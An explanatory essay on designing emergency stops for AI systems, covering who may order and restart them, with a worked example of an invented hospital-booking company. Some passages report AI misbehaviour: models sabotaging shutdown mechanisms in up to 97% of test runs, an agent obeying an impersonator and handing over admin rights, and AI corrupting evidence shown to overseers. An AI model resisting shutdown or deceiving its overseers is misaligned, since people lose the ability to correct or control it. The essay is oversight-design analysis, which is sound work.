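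The reasoning is the same as for the factory and control-room rules. A second check may prevent a false match from harming an innocent person, while stopping the system usually means that staff go back to checking faces themselves. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. This weakens the rule in some of the places where a false match could do the most harm.

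Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those that identify people at a distance.

### Who may restart

In all four arrangements below, the organisation running the system carries out the stop. The arrangements differ in who may order it and what happens afterwards.

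| Arrangement | Who may order a stop | How many must agree | How fast | Review of the stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts | Staff who receive the page | Not specified | Within 30 minutes of the page, unless the alarm is clearly false | Not specified | OpenAI promised clearer rules in August 2026 |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | One signature; any other approvals are unknown | Anthropic complied the same day | A customer went to court | Commerce Department |
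| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Secretary of Homeland Security | One, after consulting two others | As soon as practicable | The Secretary, then a federal court; a report also goes to Congress | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | One | No time limit | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's resumption of testing on 7 July shows why the last column matters. After the Hugging Face incident, the company was more careful and decided separately for each piece of work whether that work could resume. It paused one type of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests.

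OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which staff paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. They restored limited access only after writing new tests and adding monitoring. As with a factory's emergency stop, restarting was a separate decision with its own conditions.

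The AI Kill Switch Act has no such step. Its orders also don't expire, unlike Lido's GateSeal pauses. Suppose a company receives a stop order on a Monday and repairs the fault by the following Monday. By then, the 48-hour period for asking the Secretary to reconsider has passed. The Secretary could presumably still lift the order, but the bill includes no procedure for the company to show that the system is now safe, and no deadline for the Secretary to answer.

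## Can one person be allowed to stop an AI system without inviting misuse?

A stop order with no end date gives one official a great deal of power. A company that lets a night engineer stop a model alone has the same problem on a smaller scale, and can try to solve it by limiting what the stop does. The company and numbers in the following case are invented. The judgements about the company are based on reasoning, and the evidence comes from real systems and studies, which are named.

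The company runs one AI model in two services. In the first, agents read referral letters for 30 hospitals and book the patients' scans. In the second, agents watch the company's own network and block intruders. Normally, three of five holders must agree to stop the model.

At 3:10 a.m., the night engineer, one of the five holders, sees booking agents collecting passwords from hospital systems they have no reason to open. The other four holders are asleep. Suppose each takes an hour on average to answer at night. The engineer needs two of them, which takes 35 minutes on average and more than an hour about one time in seven. The attack on Hugging Face moved faster than that, so the wait could be harmful.

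### A stop with seven limits

The company therefore gives each holder a stop that needs nobody else's approval, on these terms:

1. The holder can only stop the agents. The stop gives no power to read patient records, change the model or restart anything, so nobody can use an emergency as a pretext for snooping or tampering.
2. Each holder has a named credential on a hardware key that works only when someone touches it. The log then shows whose key it was, and an intruder can't use it from a distance.
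3. All five holders get an alarm immediately, by phone as well as on screen, so misuse can't go unnoticed.
4. The one-person order lasts 60 minutes unless three holders confirm it, with the person who gave it counting as one of the three. This prevents one person from keeping the service down for days.
5. Restarting the agents takes three holders, so one person can't restart them while the danger remains.
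6. A holder who has used the stop can't use it again until three holders re-arm it, which prevents a string of one-hour stops.
7. Someone who is not a holder, and doesn't report to one, reviews every use. This deters misuse by people who want to keep their jobs, and it can reveal honest mistakes.

Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the rules for a family of linked blockchains, offers a partial precedent. A "Pause Deputy" can halt withdrawals but can't lift the halt. The pause expires automatically, and the deputy can't pause again until the Guardian, a role held by a security council, resets the mechanism. The Guardian can also dismiss the deputy. Because the deputy can cause only a temporary stop, the rules let the Guardian give the role to anyone it considers suitable.

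Optimism's version is looser. Its pause can last three months, which would be far too long for a hospital service. The deputy is also a single private key. *Proposal Preview*, by OP Labs, a company that develops Optimism's software, would let the foundation in charge of the key share it with other organisations. An alarm could then show which key paused the system but not who used it. Changing the key about every three months, as OP Labs suggests, limits how long a stolen copy works but doesn't identify who used the key.

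The invented company can justify its 60-minute limit by borrowing a rule from Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026*, under which the pause on withdrawals was to last twice as long as token holders need to react, plus a day. If the company's five holders answer as quickly in office hours as the refund company's (ten minutes on average), three of them will seldom need more than 20 minutes. Doubling that and adding a 20-minute margin gives 60 minutes.

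About one time in seven, an hour is too short for the night engineer to reach two colleagues. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving duty engineers four hours when they pause the software behind traffic lights, power grids or heating. With four hours, the night engineer would almost always reach both colleagues, but a malicious holder could also do about four times as much harm. Paying two holders to be on call each night seems better.

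Mushkani's engineers can also switch to a tested fallback instead of turning the software off. Traffic lights, for example, go back to a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. The invented company needs something similar, such as a phone line for hospitals to book urgent scans. *The Law of Stop* would require hospitals to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency, whenever an AI system is interrupted.

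The stop should work from outside the model. *The Law of Stop* explains that a model acts only through ordinary software that carries out its output, so cancelling that software's credentials works whatever the model writes. Cancelling them doesn't undo what has already happened. The engineer can stop the agents from collecting more passwords, but the hospitals still have to change the ones already taken.

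Holders may also hesitate to use a stop. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past him without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, but it makes sense to tell holders in advance that the reviewer won't punish a reasonable mistake.

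### Six ways the stop could go wrong

The table assumes, to begin with, that the one-person stop covers both services.

| Who triggers the stop | Three-of-five alone | One-person stop | Harm that remains within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angry insider | Nothing happens unless two colleagues agree | Both services stop | Delayed scans and a backlog |
| A thief with one credential | Nothing happens unless two holders agree | Both services stop | The same delays, but no access to records |
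| A holder who tries repeated stops | Nothing happens unless two colleagues agree | One stop, then no more | The same delays, once |
| An attacker who wants the defences down | The defences stay up unless two more holders agree | The defence agents stop | A break-in that may do lasting damage |
| An honest holder shown false evidence | A stop only if the evidence fools three holders, but with no time limit | An immediate stop | Delayed scans, and a longer stop if others are fooled too |
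| An AI agent with a holder's credential | Nothing happens unless two holders agree | Both services stop | Delays, and one holder can't use the stop again |

The quorum alone does better in nearly every row because every row describes a stop that nobody needed. The one-person stop is only worth having if it helps enough on nights like the engineer's, and the break-even calculation weighs those nights against the unneeded stops. The cases also show which limits matter most, and one of them requires a change to the design.

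An angry insider might stop the model on a busy Monday morning. The stop would then last an hour at most, since three of the other four holders would answer after about 11 minutes on average and could restart the agents once they had checked that nothing was wrong. Anonymous stops attract this kind of abuse. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Five named employees are much less likely to do this, but a review won't deter one who is already leaving. The company should cancel a holder's key before telling them they have lost their job.

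A quorum doesn't protect against every insider either. *Kill-Switch Malware* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports the case of Davis Lu, a software developer who planted code that locked out other employees when the company disabled Lu's account. Lu was sentenced to four years in prison. People who can change a system's software may be able to build their own way to stop it, with no time limit and no alarm, so the official stop adds little to their power.

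If a key is stolen, the first limit matters most, because it lets the key only pause the system. Optimism treats any flaw that would let its deputy do more than pause as a critical risk, since whoever had the key could then take other privileged actions. At the invented company, a thief with a holder's key could interrupt the bookings but couldn't read a referral letter. The log would name the key's owner instead of the thief, but the owner would also get the alarm and could tell the others.

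Limits on repeated stops can have gaps. Optimism's deputy can pause one chain and then pause all of them shortly before the first pause expires, which doubles the maximum pause to six months. The US government found a similar gap after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. A court blocked its six-month ban on deepwater drilling, and the government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court held that the first ruling covered only the original ban, according to *The Law of Stop*. The company's software should therefore count all of a holder's stops together, whichever hospital or service each order names.

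It is safer for the first use to disable the stop only for the holder who used it. If it disabled everyone's, a thief could use the stop on a quiet afternoon and leave the night engineer without one. Two conspirators could still stop the bookings for two hours by taking turns. Three would gain nothing by taking turns, since three holders can order a lasting stop anyway.

The most serious case is an attacker who wants the defences down. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (Mosenia, 2017) describes attacks that trigger a safety system's emergency response when there is no emergency, and demonstrates them on home and industrial systems. Such attacks can let an intruder get past access controls. At the invented company, an attacker with one key could stop the defence agents, enter the network and copy hospital passwords. The attacker would still have those passwords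 after the time limit restored the defences an hour later.

The one-person stop should therefore cover only the booking agents, and stopping the defence agents should still take three holders. However, if the defence agents were misbehaving, the engineer would have to wait 35 minutes on average for help. The two services also share a model, so a fault in one may appear in the other. I recommend keeping the quorum for the defence agents because I assume this company is more likely to face an intruder with a stolen key than a failure of those agents, but the company has to judge which is more likely.

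False evidence can fool one tired engineer more easily than three people, but a stop ordered by one person expires, while a stop ordered by the quorum does not. To preserve that safeguard, the other holders need to check a separate source before they confirm the stop, such as by phoning a hospital to ask whether its own records show the strange logins. False evidence can also hide a real emergency, and *The Law of Stop* warns that an AI system may corrupt the evidence. If a forged all-clear led three holders to restart the agents, any holder who had not yet used the one-person stop could halt them again.

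An AI agent might get a key too. *The Law of Stop* describes laboratory tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. A holder's key wouldn't help an agent resist shutdown, because it can't restart anything or block another holder's stop. Someone could also trick an agent into using the key. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A key that needs a human touch guards against both problems, though an agent might still persuade a holder to touch it.

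### If the quorum never answers

At 4:10 a.m., the engineer's hour ends and nobody has answered. The company needs to have decided in advance whether the booking agents then resume or stay stopped.

Resuming the agents limits how long one person can keep them stopped. If they stayed stopped, an attacker with one key could cause a much longer outage by also blocking the alarm, or by choosing a night when everyone was asleep. Lido's pause on withdrawals expires by itself, so according to Lido's *GateSeal*, the worst a compromised committee could do is pause withdrawals for 14 days. *The Law of Stop* proposes a similar rule for governments, under which an emergency order would lapse after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

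Resuming also limits the disruption to the hospitals, where a patient who needs an urgent scan could otherwise be kept waiting only because four people are asleep.

On the other hand, the only person who has looked at the evidence believes the agents are dangerous. The other holders' silence doesn't contradict that, and the agents may have caused the silence by interfering with the alarm. If the agents resumed at 4:10, the engineer might have to watch them go back to collecting passwords.

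Railways once had a rule for this situation. Crews clipped small explosive charges to the track to warn an approaching driver of a stalled train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who heard one explode and then saw no further signal had to treat that as a danger signal. US regulators took a similar approach when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The order set no end date, and each plane had to be repaired before it could fly.

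Some simple arithmetic helps here. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, H the harm the agents do in an hour of running, and S the harm of another hour without them. Staying stopped is better if

pH > (1 − p)S.

If the agents could do 20 times as much harm as the outage, they should stay stopped whenever the chance that the engineer is right is above about 5%. An experienced engineer who has seen agents taking passwords is probably right much more often than that.

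However, p depends on the rule itself. If a stop lasts until someone answers, attackers have more reason to trigger one, so a larger share of unanswered stops will be malicious. The company can offset this by keeping the wait short. Its holders will be awake by seven, so an unanswered stop would last about three more hours, and hospital staff can book scans by phone until then. On these assumptions, I would keep the agents stopped.

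A middle course may be better still. After the hour, the company could start a fresh copy of the booking service that only drafts bookings for hospital staff to approve. The agents would have new credentials and no access to other systems, and restoring their full powers would require three holders. The hospitals would then have some extra work overnight if the stop was malicious, and the dangerous powers would stay off if it was justified. The company would have to build and test this mode beforehand, and the mode would be a poor choice if the agents could do harm just by reading letters.

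The answer would be different for a model with no adequate fallback. If it adjusted patients' breathing support and no staff could take over, restarting it automatically would be less dangerous than leaving it off, unless the model was likely to do something fatal. It might be better not to let one person stop such a system.

Someone also has to look after a system once it is stopped. In July 2013, a parked oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, caught fire, and firefighters shut down its locomotive. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the hand brakes could not hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town, derailed and burned, killing 47 people. A stopped booking service is less dangerous, but someone still has to check during the night that the phone line is working and that no urgent referral is waiting unread.

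### Alternatives to a one-person stop

The company could keep the quorum and make it faster. If two other holders are on call and each answers in five minutes on average, the engineer would get one more approval in about two and a half minutes. A rule of two approvals would then prevent most wrongful stops while adding only a short delay. I would prefer this to a one-person stop if the company can afford the staff and a few minutes of harm is tolerable. The company would still need a plan for when both holders' phones fail.

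Real response times suggest that committees can be slower than this. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. A fixed set of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, a committee took 60 to 90 minutes, and a general vote took days or weeks. But some of the key holders also needed several signatures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting one person act. The key holders also had a lower success rate in containing losses, 38% against 54% for the committees. Only nine cases involved committees, and the two groups may have dealt with different kinds of attack, but acting faster didn't guarantee a better result.

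Another way to speed up a quorum is to collect its approvals in advance. OP Labs kept pause orders that a group had already signed, and authorised staff could send one without asking anybody. This is in effect a one-person stop, since the group approved the order before any emergency arose. Certain software upgrades also meant signing the orders again, and OP Labs proposed the deputy's key because this was inconvenient. A company can also have both a one-person stop and a group stop. Elem and Talmon describe a lending service, Liqwid, whose core team can halt it with one signature when its price data fail, while a separate group needs four signatures to pause it.

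An automatic pause would be faster than either, and it would have no operator to bribe and no key to steal. It works best where the limit is clear. The booking agents should never use a password that isn't on their list, so software could suspend any agent that tried, perhaps before the engineer noticed. False alarms are a problem with vaguer rules, and some failures break no rule. One participant on Lido's forum pointed out that outside events can make a system fail while it still passes all its own checks. OP Labs expects a future version of Optimism to pause automatically when independent proof systems disagree, but says a manual pause may still be worth keeping. The invented company should probably have both an automatic and a manual pause.

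It could also limit the engineer's one-person stop to the agents at a single hospital, so that a wrongful stop would do about a thirtieth of the harm. In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions aimed at particular accounts or features had a median containment success of 26%, compared with 10% for those affecting a whole service or network, and they were slightly faster. This is encouraging, but the difference may arise because people choose narrow stops when they already understand the problem well.

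A narrow stop fails if the problem has spread further than anyone realises. After an attack in November 2025, the blockchain developer Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign approvals that let another address move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. At 3:10 a.m., the engineer doesn't know how many hospitals the agents have reached. A stop that covers all the booking agents is safer for the first hour. The holders can then reopen unaffected hospitals one at a time.

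### Will the exception become routine?

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws now depend on it. The Norwegian hospitals' general exception shows that the same thing can happen to an access rule.

A stop is less tempting than those overrides, because an engineer who stops 30 hospitals' bookings wakes four colleagues and has to explain it to a reviewer, while a nurse who overrides a record can carry on working. The more likely problem is that engineers will use the stop to clear ordinary faults because it is quicker than finding the cause. The reviewer should watch for repeated stops over the same fault. Sleepy holders could also get used to approving whatever appears on their phones. Asking each of them to record what they checked would make this easier to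 spot.

One protection against misuse is to make the power lapse. After StakeWise, a financial service on Ethereum, used emergency powers to recover $20.7 million in November 2025, its team began a vote to give them up. MakerDAO, a lending service, abandoned an emergency shutdown that Elem and Talmon say was hard to maintain, partly because someone might trigger it maliciously.

However, a fixed end date can be a mistake. When thieves attacked the exchange Balancer that same month, its team could pause newer pools of money, but the attack succeeded on some older pools whose pause period had run out. The company should instead require three holders to renew the one-person stop every year, after reading the reviews of its use. If they forget, the software should warn them for some weeks before the power lapses.

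Drills are also necessary, although they make using the keys somewhat routine. Optimism tested its pause on a practice network in April 2025 and scheduled a test on the live one for May, according to its *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025). The company could run its drills on a copy of the booking service, so that holders practise using their keys without delaying any scans. It should announce the drills in advance, because an attacker could take advantage of holders who assume an unexpected alarm is only a test.
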